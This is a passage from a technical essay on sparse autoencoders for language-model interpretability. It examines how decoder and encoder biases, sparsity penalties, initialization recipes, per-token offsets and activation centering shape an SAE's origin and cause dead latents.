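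Many groups can also be entirely off. Suppose that this happens in a fraction $q_0$ of the data, and that the $K$ members are orthogonal, equally long and equally common in the rest. L1 puts the offset at the off state if $q_0$ is at least $1/(1+\sqrt K)$, and L0 does so if $q_0$ is above $1/(K+1)$. For 100 members, these thresholds are about 9% and 1%. The L1 threshold is higher when the members' directions are more similar, because their pulls on the offset cancel less, and it approaches one half when the directions nearly coincide. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* uses a different argument to show that a code with one latent per member is stable for any arrangement of the directions if the group is off at least half the time.

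### More columns move the origin

The geometric median also appears when the data have no groups, provided the dictionary is wide enough. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* considers a dictionary with as many columns as the optimum requires. If several columns of length 1 reconstruct a data point, its coefficients sum to at least its distance from the offset, by the triangle inequality. A single column pointing from the offset to the data point achieves that minimum. The L1 penalty of the best wide dictionary is therefore the sum of the distances $\lVert x_i-b\rVert$, so for an almost exact fit the best offset is the geometric median of the data.

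Points on the same ray from the offset can share a column, so only one column is needed per ray. When the paper's 30-latent dictionary was fitted to points arranged in a cross, the offset landed where the arms meet and only four latents were active.

The geometric median of the four points in the plane is $(4,2)$. This point could not serve as the origin with two independent columns, but it can with three, where each column points from it toward one of the other three points.

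| Origin | Columns | L1 | Nonzero coefficients | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| (5, 1) | 2 | 6.24 | 3 | 14 |
| (4, 2) | 3 | 4.24 | 3 | 6 |
| (3.75, 1.75), the mean | 4 | 4.33 | 4 | 5.5 |

So the origin that L1 favors depends on the size of the dictionary, even when the four points and the penalty stay the same. Adding one column changes $(4,2)$ from an equal mixture of two directions to the origin, where every coefficient is zero. A real SAE has far fewer latents than training activations, so the geometric median is a limit that its decoder bias needn't reach.

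### Penalizing the weights too

A squared penalty favors the mean only if the scale of the dictionary is fixed. Dorrell and colleagues instead penalize the squared weights along with the squared activity. They use this to explain why some neurons, such as those in the retina, come in pairs, with an ON cell that responds to increases in a variable and an OFF cell that responds to decreases. Their code for a single variable $I$ minimizes

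$$\langle\lVert z\rVert^2\rangle+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad w^{\top}z+b=I,\quad z\ge0,$$

and the encoder can be any function. It no longer has to be linear, as in their tight scattering theorem, so a latent can switch off partway through the variable's range and the offset can be anywhere in it.

Suppose that a latent contributes an amount with mean square $r^2$ to the reconstruction. If we multiply its activity by $\alpha$ and divide its weight by $\alpha$, it costs $\alpha^2r^2+\lambda/\alpha^2$. The best $\alpha$ makes this $2\sqrt\lambda\,r$. Each latent therefore pays in proportion to the root mean square of its contribution, and for the on/off feature the total is

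$$2\sqrt\lambda\left[\sqrt p\,(1-t)+\sqrt{1-p}\;t\right].$$

This is again a straight line in $t$, so the more frequent state wins and the mean no longer does.

For a variable with several levels and a lowest value of zero, Dorrell and colleagues start with the offset at zero and raise it by a small amount $b$. Leaving out the factor $2\sqrt\lambda$, the ON latent then saves $b\langle I\rangle/\sqrt{\langle I^2\rangle}$. But the zeros now need an OFF latent, which costs $b\sqrt{P(I=0)}$. A single channel is better if

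$$P(I=0)>\frac{\langle I\rangle^2}{\langle I^2\rangle}.$$

In their simulations, adding zeros to the data made the OFF channel shrink until it disappeared at this threshold. If the penalty were on squared activity alone, a new OFF latent would add only an amount proportional to $b^2$. For small $b$, that increase is negligible next to the reduction from moving the offset, so moving it away from zero would always lower the penalty.

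An on/off feature meets the threshold only if it is on less than half the time, as with L1. A feature whose strength varies when it is on can be on more often, up to two thirds of the time if the strengths are exponentially distributed. The L1 limit is still one half. In the example with levels 0 to 3, only 40% of the values are zero, which is below the right-hand side of 0.51, so the code needs both channels. The best offset is about 0.85, which is not the mode, median or mean.

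For a group with one latent per member, the offset that minimizes the same cost is the $c$ that minimizes $\sum_k\sqrt{p_k}\,\lVert d_k-c\rVert$. This is a geometric median in which rare members have more weight than under L1. In an orthogonal group of ten members, if the other nine are equally common, a member must be present in at least 83% of the data to become the origin, compared with 43% under L1.

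### Approximate reconstruction

SAEs don't reconstruct their data exactly, so the offset also fills in whatever part of a data point the code leaves out. The table gives the total loss, squared error plus penalty, for a data point at distance $r$ from the offset if a column of length 1 points from the offset directly toward it.

| Penalty | Cost of a point at distance $r$ |
|---|---|
| L0 with weight $\lambda$ | $r^2$ if $r^2\le\lambda$, otherwise $\lambda$ |
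| L1 with weight $2\lambda$ | $r^2$ if $r\le\lambda$, otherwise $2\lambda r-\lambda^2$ |
| Squared with weight $\lambda$ | $\lambda r^2/(1+\lambda)$ |

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives the L1 row. Points within $\lambda$ of the offset have a zero code and affect the offset as they would a mean, while points farther away affect it as they would a median. With L0, distant points don't affect the offset at all, so it tends to settle where the data are densest. The squared penalty still gives the mean.

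For an on/off feature with $p<\tfrac12$, the L1 row gives $t=\lambda p/(1-p)$ for $\lambda\le 1-p$. The offset starts at the off state and moves gradually toward the mean as the penalty grows. Beyond $\lambda=1-p$ it stays at the mean, and the latent never switches on. With L0, the offset stays at the off state until $\lambda=1-p$ and then jumps to the mean.

Shrinkage, which Anthropic's update lists as an unsolved problem, causes the gradual movement under L1. The offset makes up for the average shortfall, but it adds that amount to every point, including those where the feature is off.

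In a real SAE, the shortfall is about as large as this theory predicts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* examined an SAE with 24,576 latents trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. At an optimum, the error left along an active latent's column should equal $\lambda$, which was about 2.32 for a typical token. The measured value was 2.38 for a typical latent.

### SAEs that fix the number of active latents

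A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents but does not penalize their size, so nothing in its loss pulls the offset toward the geometric median. If a trade leaves an exact fit with at most $k$ active latents, the TopK loss does not change.

TopK's preferences resemble those of L0 when latents are scarce. With two columns and $k=1$, the four points can't all be fitted from $(3,1)$, because no two rays from there pass through the other three points. The fit is exact from $(5,1)$, and also from $(6,0)$ with columns along $(-1,1)$ and $(-3,1)$. L0 is lower at $(5,1)$, where one point has an all-zero code, than at $(6,0)$, where none does. TopK allows both equally, since a latent left unused on one point can't be used on another. BatchTopK is closer to L0 because it limits the number of active latents across a whole batch, so points can share them unevenly.

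When $k$ is too small, some active features lose their place among the top $k$. If a feature's direction is orthogonal to the others, the best offset along it is the mean of the points that don't use its latent. For a feature that is on in a fraction $p$ of the data and loses its place in a fraction $r$ of those cases, that gives

$$t=\frac{pr}{pr+1-p}.$$

With $p=0.1$ and $r=0.2$, the offset contains about 2% of the feature. Rare features hardly affect the offset unless their latents are often left out.

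Features that are active much of the time are a better test. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* scored each latent by how close any other latent came to having the opposite encoder and decoder directions. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9 out of 1. The pattern appeared in TopK SAEs and in JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own threshold, and on both GPT-2 and Gemma. Such a pair suggests that the offset lies inside the range of the data along that direction, with one latent for each side.

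*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* attributes the pairs to L1 and points out that dense latents are active at most half the time, as expected if the offset is at the median. But TopK produces the pairs without an L1 penalty. If a variable's values are spread symmetrically around a single peak, its mean, median and mode are the same, and every criterion discussed here puts the offset in the middle. The pairs are evidence against an origin at one end of the range, but only a skewed variable could show whether the offset is at the mean, median or mode.

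## What do the bias terms of a sparse autoencoder do?

When the codes of a factorization are free variables, the penalty and the size of the dictionary determine the best offset. An SAE has to compute its codes, and its encoder has biases too. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), whose design many later SAEs followed, the equations are

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

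The decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is the origin of the code. The encoder subtracts the same vector from its input, as a tied pre-encoder bias, so that each activation is measured from that origin. The encoder bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ has one entry per latent, which sets how large the latent's input must be for it to switch on.

### Tying adds no new functions

Multiplying out the encoder's input gives

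$$W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}=W_{\text{enc}}x+(b_{\text{enc}}-W_{\text{enc}}b_{\text{dec}}).$$

The bracket on the right doesn't depend on $x$, so an encoder without the subtraction computes the same codes if its encoder bias equals that bracket. Rajamanoharan and colleagues rely on this equivalence in a derivation when they set the pre-encoder bias to zero "without loss of generality".

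For the four points $(3,1)$, $(5,1)$, $(3,3)$ and $(4,2)$, with the origin at $(3,1)$ and the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the encoder matrix is the identity. The encoder bias is $(0,0)$ with tying and $(-3,-1)$ without it, but the codes and reconstructions are the same. A strongly negative encoder bias can therefore mean that a latent has a high threshold, or only that the data lie far from zero. Two SAEs must be written in the same form, both tied or both untied, before we can compare their encoder biases.

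Although the two forms can represent the same functions, gradient descent treats them differently. In the untied form, changing $b_{\text{dec}}$ moves the reconstructions and leaves the codes alone. In the tied form it also changes the input of every latent, so the gradient has a second term:

$$\nabla_{b_{\text{dec}}}^{\text{tied}}=\nabla_{b_{\text{dec}}}^{\text{untied}}-W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}\,\nabla_{b_{\text{enc}}}.$$

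If we add the same vector $c$ to every activation, a tied SAE can compensate by adding $c$ to its decoder bias. An untied SAE must also subtract $W_{\text{enc}}c$ from its encoder bias, which changes the bias of every latent.

The initial biases matter for the same reason. Suppose the activations are single numbers, 10 in 90% of cases and 12 in the rest, and the SAE has one latent with encoder and decoder weights of 1. If all biases start at zero, the fit is already exact, but the latent is always on, with a value of 10 or 12 and an average L1 penalty of 10.2. If a tied SAE starts with $b_{\text{dec}}=10$, the latent is 0 or 2 and the average penalty is 0.2. Without tying, training can get from the first solution to the second only by raising the decoder bias by 10 and lowering the encoder bias by 10, and the fit gets worse along the way unless the two change at the same rate.

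If the encoder has no bias, tying does add functions. The TopK SAE of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, computes

$$f(x)=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})\big).$$

If $b_{\text{dec}}$ were not subtracted from the activation, the choice of the $k$ largest latents would depend only on the activation's direction from the origin. The subtraction makes it depend on the direction from $b_{\text{dec}}$ instead, which is learned. This is still less flexible than a free encoder bias, which has one adjustable number for each latent. For GPT-2 small, $b_{\text{dec}}$ has 768, one for each dimension of the activations.

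On GPT-2 small, with about 128,000 latents and $k=32$, Gao and colleagues found the same reconstruction error at convergence with and without an encoder bias. Training without it converged slightly more slowly, which they suspect may be due to the encoder's learning rate. They point out that a TopK SAE already has a threshold, which adjusts for each activation so that exactly $k$ latents pass it.

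### One number for the threshold and the strength

In a ReLU SAE with tying, let $w_j$ be the encoder row of latent $j$ and $\beta_j$ its encoder bias. The latent is active when

$$w_j^{\top}(x-b_{\text{dec}})>-\beta_j,$$

and its value is then $w_j^{\top}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+\beta_j$. A negative bias is useful because other features often overlap a little with $w_j$, and the threshold keeps the latent at zero when they do. But the same bias also lowers the latent's value whenever it is active.

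To see the effect, suppose a feature has strength $s$ along a decoder column of length 1. The encoder multiplies the strength by a gain $g$, and the encoder bias is $-\theta$. The latent's value is $gs-\theta$ when that is positive, and it equals $s$ only at

$$s=\frac{\theta}{g-1}.$$

The table below gives values for two choices of gain, with $\theta=1$. The last column shows a latent whose threshold determines only whether it is on.

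| True strength | Gain 1 | Gain 1.5 | Threshold without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

With gain 1, every active value is too low by 1. With gain 1.5, the latent is right at strength 2, too low below it and too high above it. Scaling the decoder column has the same effect as changing the gain, so it can't correct the error. The decoder bias can't correct it because it also shifts points where the feature is off. If the feature always has the same strength when it is on, a suitable gain removes the error. Otherwise the error remains even with no sparsity penalty, and an L1 penalty adds shrinkage.

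The last column comes from ProLU, an activation function that outputs $m=w_j^{\top}(x-b_{\text{dec}})$ unchanged if both $m$ and $m+\beta_j$ are positive, and zero otherwise. The bias then affects the output only by switching the latent on or off, so its ordinary gradient is zero and it must be trained with an artificial one. Any improvement over ReLU could therefore come from the artificial gradient instead of the more accurate values.

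Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, have two encoder biases. Both come after the subtraction of the decoder bias:

$$f(x)=\mathbf 1\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{gate}}>0\big]\otimes\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{mag}}\big).$$

The first factor is 1 for latents that are on and 0 for the others, and the second gives their strengths. Each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is a positive multiple $e^{r}$ of the same row of $W_{\text{gate}}$. The encoder is therefore equivalent to a single linear layer followed by JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless its input exceeds the threshold

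$$b_{\text{mag}}-e^{r}b_{\text{gate}}.$$

Setting $e^{r}=1$, $b_{\text{gate}}=-1$ and $b_{\text{mag}}=0$ gives the last column of the table again.

Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for comparable reconstructions, and their reconstructions were not systematically too small. Better magnitudes explain only part of this improvement. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of an ordinary SAE and learned a new scale and shift for each latent, the adjusted SAE still performed worse than a Gated SAE. The L1 penalty must also have affected which directions the ordinary SAE learned.

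### The code at the origin

The all-zero code reconstructs $b_{\text{dec}}$, but the encoder doesn't have to assign that code to $b_{\text{dec}}$. With tying and a ReLU encoder,

$$f(b_{\text{dec}})=\mathrm{ReLU}(b_{\text{enc}}).$$

If latent $j$ has an encoder bias of 0.5 and the other encoder biases are negative, the SAE reconstructs its own origin as $b_{\text{dec}}+0.5\,d_j$. Some encoders never produce the all-zero code. For example, if activations lie on a line and two latents have encoder weights 1 and −1 and biases of 0.5, every point on the line activates at least one of them.

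Negative biases have the opposite effect. If both biases are −1, every activation within distance 1 of the origin has the all-zero code, and the SAE reconstructs each one as $b_{\text{dec}}$.

For an untied SAE, the code at the origin $b_{\text{dec}}$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}b_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{enc}})$, so the signs of the encoder biases alone don't determine it. In a tied TopK SAE with no encoder bias, the encoder's input at the origin is zero, so the code is zero too. In this case $b_{\text{dec}}$ is the origin for the encoder as well as the decoder, and doubling an activation's displacement from it doubles the latents and keeps the same ones active.

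### An always-active latent can replace the decoder bias

Suppose that latent $k$ is active on every activation and never falls below some $c>0$. We can move this constant part into the decoder bias:

$$b_{\text{dec}}+z_kd_k=(b_{\text{dec}}+c\,d_k)+(z_k-c)\,d_k.$$

An encoder usually can't reproduce this shift exactly, but it can for an always-active latent, because lowering that latent's encoder bias by $c$ lowers its value by exactly $c$ on every input. With tying, the shift also lowers the input of each latent $j$ by $c\,w_j^{\top}d_k$, so its encoder bias has to rise by that amount. If $w_k^{\top}d_k=1$, this rise cancels the decrease of $c$ for latent $k$, and its encoder bias doesn't need to change.

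In the extreme case, a latent has an encoder row of zeros and a positive encoder bias $c$. It outputs $c$ for every activation and adds the fixed vector $c\,d_k$ to the reconstruction, as a decoder bias would. An SAE with no decoder bias can learn an offset this way.

The sparsity penalty affects where the constant ends up. An L1 penalty pushes it toward the decoder bias, which isn't penalized. Moving the constant out of a latent lowers an L0 penalty only if the latent then reaches zero for some activations. With TopK, the loss is the same however the constant is divided between the latent and the decoder bias, unless removing it from the latent frees one of the k places that another latent could use.

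The decoder bias of a TopK SAE can omit part of what all the reconstructions have in common. We can recover the missing part by adding the smallest contribution of each always-active latent to the bias.

### How the training recipes changed

The table lists five recipes. The last comes from OpenMOSS's *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)*, the documentation of a current training library.

| Recipe | Encoder's input | Decoder bias starts at | Encoder bias starts at |
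|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | $x-b_{\text{dec}}$ | Geometric median of the data | PyTorch's default |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | $x$ | Zero | Zero |
| Gao and colleagues, TopK | $x-b_{\text{dec}}$ | Geometric median of a sample | No encoder bias |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | $x$ | Zero | A value that gives each latent a target firing rate |
| OpenMOSS, current | $x$ | Geometric median | Based on the mean input of each latent |

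Bricken and colleagues adopted the tied bias after tests on toy data that contained a constant offset. The autoencoder failed one of their diagnostic checks until they added a learned bias to both the decoder's output and the encoder's input. They list this change first among their architectural changes, which they rank in rough order of importance. They support the changes with intuition and anecdotal evidence but no rigorous ablations.

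The toy result doesn't show that the biases had to be tied. If the toy model had a free encoder bias, subtracting the decoder bias from the input can only have made a good solution easier to find. The geometric median is a sensible initial value for the decoder bias, since an L1 penalty with a wide enough dictionary favors it.

Bricken and colleagues also reset latents that stopped activating during training. They picked an activation that the SAE reconstructed badly, scaled it to length 1 and used it as the latent's new decoder column. They set the encoder row to a shorter vector in the same direction and the encoder bias to zero. As they describe it, the new column points toward the chosen activation from the origin rather than from the decoder bias. If the decoder bias is $(10,0)$ and the activation is $(10,1)$, the new column is about $(0.995,0.100)$. But the SAE already outputs the decoder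 bias when all latents are zero, so the part left to reconstruct is $(0,1)$. Subtracting the decoder bias before scaling would make the new column $(0,1)$.

### A hidden bias in the encoder weights

In the widest SAEs of 2023, most latents almost never activated and had no obvious interpretation. Neel Nanda trained similar SAEs on another one-layer model and found that the encoder rows of the rarely active latents were nearly identical, while their decoder columns were not. One input activated 95% of these latents. He could not interpret the shared encoder direction, which was the same across training runs.

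In February 2024, Anthropic traced the direction to a few of the transformer's neurons that are only weakly active throughout the dataset. The pre-encoder bias made the encoder's input from these neurons nearly constant and nonzero. If a neuron is almost always at 0 and its entry in the decoder bias is 0.1, the encoder almost always receives −0.1. An encoder weight of 5 on that neuron then lowers the latent's input by 0.5, just as a lower encoder bias would.

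When the gradient pushes a latent's values down, training lowers the encoder bias and increases the weights on the weakly active neurons. Latents that never developed a useful decoder direction lost their weights on the other neurons, so only their shared direction remained. Ordinary latents had similar weights on the weakly active neurons but also had large weights on other neurons.

Anthropic presents this as a hypothesis with some experimental support. The hypothesis is an explanation of why the encoder rows look alike, and it treats the L1 penalty as the cause of the inactivity itself. It also implies that the encoder bias can understate a latent's real threshold, since part of the threshold may be in the weights. Passing $x$ to the encoder without subtraction would remove the constant input for neurons that stay near zero.

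Two months later, Anthropic published a recipe that passed $x$ directly to the encoder, with both biases starting at zero and the encoder matrix starting as the transpose of the decoder matrix. The team didn't explain why it dropped the tied bias or test every change separately, so the effect of removing the tied bias alone is unknown. Gated SAEs, from the same year, kept the tied bias, as did TopK SAEs.

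Starting the bias at zero causes a problem when the mean activation is large compared with the spread around it. At the start of training, each latent's input is then mostly the dot product of its encoder row with the mean, so the latent is on for nearly every activation if its row points toward the mean and off for nearly every activation if it points away.

### Starting each latent at a chosen firing rate

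Anthropic's recipe of January 2025 avoids this by setting the encoder biases from data. In its JumpReLU encoder, a latent is active when $w_j^{\top}x+\beta_j$ exceeds a learned threshold, initially about 1.1. For an SAE with $m$ latents, the team passes a sample of activations through the encoder and chooses each $\beta_j$ so that latent $j$ fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of them. With a million latents, each one fires 1% of the time, and about 10,000 are active on a typical activation.

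Let $q_j$ be the value that $w_j^{\top}x$ exceeds in the desired fraction of the sample. The initial bias is then

$$\beta_j\approx1.1-q_j.$$

If we add a vector $c$ to all activations, $q_j$ rises by $w_j^{\top}c$ and the encoder bias falls by the same amount. At the start of training, this initialization therefore compensates for the data's location as fully as a tied bias would, and also adjusts for how widely each latent's input varies. The decoder bias can start at zero without affecting which latents are on. Anthropic considers the initialization important for keeping latents from dying, but again didn't test all the choices extensively.

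*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* also links the biases to how often latents should activate, through the range of biases that its theory of feature recovery permits.

OpenMOSS recommends initializing both biases from data. The decoder bias starts at the geometric median of the activations, which the documentation describes as more robust than zero when activations are skewed or off-center. The encoder bias is set from the mean of each latent's input. If the mean enters with a minus sign, the encoder bias starts at $-W_{\text{enc}}\bar x$, which is the same as subtracting the mean activation $\bar x$ from the encoder's input. The encoder's initial origin is then the mean, while the decoder's is the geometric median.

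Other libraries keep the tied bias. Decode Research's *Training SAEs* has an option for it, which the example configuration turns on. AI Safety Foundation's *Tied Bias* describes an implementation that stores one parameter, subtracts it before encoding, and adds it back after decoding. The decoder bias itself is optional in OpenMOSS but on by default.

### A separate offset for each token

All of these recipes give the SAE a single origin. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, add an offset that depends on the current token, the word or piece of a word at the position where the activation was recorded. A lookup table holds one learned vector $e_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary, and the decoder becomes

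$$\hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}+e_t.$$

The all-zero code now reconstructs $b_{\text{dec}}+e_t$, so there is one origin per token.

Their reason is that much of an activation is predictable from the current token alone, even in deep layers. Some short token sequences occur more than a million times as often as others in the training text, so an SAE can reduce its error by giving common tokens their own latents. In one widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens. A per-token offset can supply the part of the activation that the token predicts without using any latents.

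The table behaves like a group of latents with no sparsity penalty, of which exactly one is active, always at strength 1. Adding any vector to $b_{\text{dec}}$ and subtracting it from every $e_t$ leaves the sums $b_{\text{dec}}+e_t$ unchanged, so only these sums have a definite meaning.

The encoder subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$ but not $e_t$. Subtracting $e_t$ as well would let the encoder compute functions that it can't compute now, because $W_{\text{enc}}e_t$ varies by token and the encoder bias is fixed. Leaving $e_t$ out makes it possible to compute the codes without knowing the token. But the encoder still receives the token's full contribution to the activation, so the latents have to learn not to respond to the part that the table supplies. They appear to have largely learned this, since the encoder rows resemble single-token activations much less than those of an ordinary TopK SAE do.

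Each table entry starts as half of the activation that the model produces for that token alone after the start-of-text marker. Dooms and Wilhelm's longer post, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, reports that the final share depends on the starting share. The share could settle near 0.3 from one starting value, while from another it rose toward 0.5 and gave a better loss. Training therefore doesn't reliably find the best per-token origins by itself. The table needs a much higher learning rate than the rest of the SAE because an entry changes only when its token occurs.

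### What the token offsets improved

On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the SAEs with a table used about 25% fewer active latents for the same reconstruction quality. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the final scores of ordinary TopK SAEs 6 to 10 times sooner. Dooms and Wilhelm also tested SAEs with 50 active latents on Pythia-1.4B, a larger model. They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured the relative increase in the model's loss.

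| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary TopK | With token offsets | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

The advantage shrinks with depth here, as we would expect if later layers depend more on context. But these SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, and on GPT-2 small the advantage did not visibly shrink with depth.

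The latents also seemed more interesting. In a blind rating of 20 latents per SAE, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average for TopK rose from 1.7 to 3.0. Dooms and Wilhelm call this preliminary because the sample is small. Because of a mistake, the table in their ReLU SAE also stayed at its starting values throughout training, so that SAE's results show the effect of a fixed per-token offset rather than a learned one.

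The comparison of active latents also leaves out the size of the table. Each of the 12,288 latents has an encoder row and a decoder column, about 24,600 vectors in all, and the table adds roughly 50,000. Counting the token's vector as one extra active latent would barely change the sparsity figures, but an ordinary SAE with as many parameters as the SAE and table combined might also perform better. In the comments on *Tokenized SAEs*, a reader asked for a baseline with the same total number of features. The reply was that the suggestion was fair and would be looked into, but that table entries can't vary in strength as latents do.

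The decoder also receives the token's identity as input. This is probably a small advantage for residual activations, since they usually already contain a lot of information about the current token.

Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to short sequences of tokens. *Priors in time* (2026) finds that language model activations also change systematically through a text, while standard SAEs implicitly treat concepts at different positions as independent. A table indexed by the current token can't represent these changes, because it gives a token the same offset wherever it appears.

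## Does it matter whether activations are centered before training?

Centering activations before training matters for some models. Without it, most of the SAE's latents never activate, even though a decoder bias can learn any offset. Many people center their activations, but the term "centering" can mean three different operations.

Mean-centering subtracts the dataset's mean activation $\mu$ from every activation. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) does this before training an SAE on an image classifier. Per-vector centering subtracts the average of each activation's own coordinates from that activation. Gao and colleagues center their inputs this way and then scale each vector to length 1. A centered start leaves the activations unchanged and only initializes the decoder bias, which training can then change. Gao and colleagues also initialize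 the bias this way, using the geometric median.

For the four points from the earlier examples, the two subtractions give different results.

| Point | After mean-centering | After per-vector centering |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (−0.75, −0.75) | (1, −1) |
| (5, 1) | (1.25, −0.75) | (2, −2) |
| (3, 3) | (−0.75, 1.25) | (0, 0) |
| (4, 2) | (0.25, 0.25) | (1, −1) |

Per-vector centering makes $(3,1)$ and $(4,2)$ identical, because they differ by the same amount in both coordinates. This matters less in 768 dimensions, where it removes only one of the 768 directions. But it doesn't center the dataset, since the vectors in the last column have the mean $(1,-1)$. If one of 1,000 coordinates is always near 1,000 and the others are near zero, each vector's average is about 1, so the large coordinate only falls to about 999.

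### A shift changes only the biases

Take any SAE whose decoder bias and encoder bias are free and carry no penalty. Add a vector $c$ to every activation, and change the biases to

$$b_{\text{dec}}'=b_{\text{dec}}+c,\qquad b_{\text{enc}}'=b_{\text{enc}}-W_{\text{enc}}c.$$

The encoder's input for the shifted activation is

$$W_{\text{enc}}(x+c)+b_{\text{enc}}-W_{\text{enc}}c=W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}},$$

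so the code is the same as before. The reconstruction and its target both move by $c$, which leaves the error unchanged. The sparsity penalty depends only on the codes and the dictionary, so it doesn't change either. With a tied bias, the first change is enough.

Every SAE for the original data therefore has a partner for the shifted data with the same dictionary, codes and loss. Subtracting $c$ reverses the shift, so the best attainable loss is the same for both datasets. Mean-centering is the case $c=-\mu$, so it can't improve that loss. It also can't remove a bad local optimum, because the partner of a local optimum is also a local optimum.

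Centering can still change where training starts and which path it takes. For a tied SAE, starting the bias at $\mu$ on the original data gives the same training as starting it at zero on mean-centered data. The gradients are equal at the start, so after every step the biases still differ by $\mu$ and the other parameters are equal. Without tying, the two training runs differ even if the biases start at matching values, because the gradient of an encoder row is a multiple of the raw activation $x$, which still contains $\mu$.

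Sharma mean-centers the activations so that the SAE learns variation around the average instead of a shared offset. Because that SAE has a trainable decoder bias, centering may help training but doesn't change which solution is best.

### What breaks the argument

The argument fails if the SAE has no offset. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes an SAE for steering vectors, which people add to a model's activations to change its behavior. Its decoder has no bias, so every reconstruction is a combination of dictionary columns alone. This is reasonable for steering vectors because adding a zero vector changes nothing. But if the data had a constant offset, the latents would have to supply it.

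A frozen bias causes the same problem unless it is frozen at a good value. Weight decay on the bias causes a milder version. If the dictionary is empty and the loss is the squared error plus $\kappa\lVert b\rVert^2$, the best bias is $\mu/(1+\kappa)$ instead of $\mu$. The shortfall is proportional to the mean, so shifting the data changes the fit.

The argument also fails if we scale each vector to length 1, because the result then depends on where the origin is. The points $(10,0)$ and $(10,1)$ are about 0.1 apart after scaling. If we subtract their mean first, they become $(0,-0.5)$ and $(0,0.5)$, which are 2 apart after scaling. Dividing the whole dataset by one constant doesn't have this effect.

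*Beyond Task Success* (2026), which studies models for robot control, combines several of these operations. It subtracts a learned pre-bias, then the vector's own average, and then scales the result to length 1. The decoder reconstructs this normalized vector, so the pre-bias determines the reconstruction target as well as affecting the encoding. If gradients flow through the target, training can lower the loss by moving the pre-bias far from all the data, which makes the normalized vectors nearly identical.

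### The mean is not the origin

Rearranging the formula for the best offset gives

$$\mu-b=D\,\mathbb E[z].$$

The mean equals the origin only if the average contribution is zero, which is unusual when codes are nonnegative and features are rare.

To see how large the gap is, suppose there are $m$ features with orthogonal directions of length 1, and each is on with strength 1 in a fraction $p$ of the data. The gap has length $p\sqrt m$, and an activation's root-mean-square distance from $b$ is $\sqrt{pm}$. The ratio is

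$$\frac{p\sqrt m}{\sqrt{pm}}=\sqrt p.$$

With 10,000 features and $p=0.01$, about 100 features are on at a time. A typical activation is at distance 10 from $b$ and the mean is at distance 1, a ratio of 10%. If the strengths are exponentially distributed instead of equal, the ratio falls to about 7%.

One frequent, strong feature can make the gap much larger. If we add a feature that is on 40% of the time with strength 10, the gap grows to 4.1 and the typical distance to 11.8, so the gap is 35% of the typical distance.

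The dictionary also has to include the feature. *Feature Hedging* (2025) trains an SAE with a single latent on data with two orthogonal features and no offset. The latent learns one feature correctly, and the decoder bias picks up the other at strength 0.2, the probability that this second feature is on. The formula gives the same answer, because the dictionary contributes nothing in the second feature's direction, so the bias has to match the mean there. A decoder bias can therefore equal the mean in directions that no latent covers and the features' common off state in the others.

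*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have a group of frequently active latents whose decoder columns align with the decoder bias. Part of the gap between the mean and the bias in those SAEs must therefore lie along the bias.

On mean-centered data the best bias is $-D\,\mathbb E[z]$, which usually isn't zero. An SAE for centered data still needs its decoder bias.

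### How a large mean produces dead latents

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) asked in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* why identical TopK SAEs work well on some models and badly on others. Almost no latents were dead (never active on any input) on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

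In the layers with many dead latents, a few coordinates have large values that barely change from one activation to the next. Simon and colleagues measure this by

$$\gamma=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. Rare features on their own give a small $\gamma$. If $b=0$ in the example with 10,000 features, $\gamma$ is about 0.1. For on/off features with orthogonal directions, $\gamma$ can't exceed 1 as long as each feature is on at most half the time. A much larger value means that the data have a real offset, or that many features share a common direction, which acts like one.

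At the start of training, the biases are zero and each encoder row $w$ is a random vector of length 1. A latent's input is then

$$w^{\top}x=w^{\top}\mu+w^{\top}(x-\mu).$$

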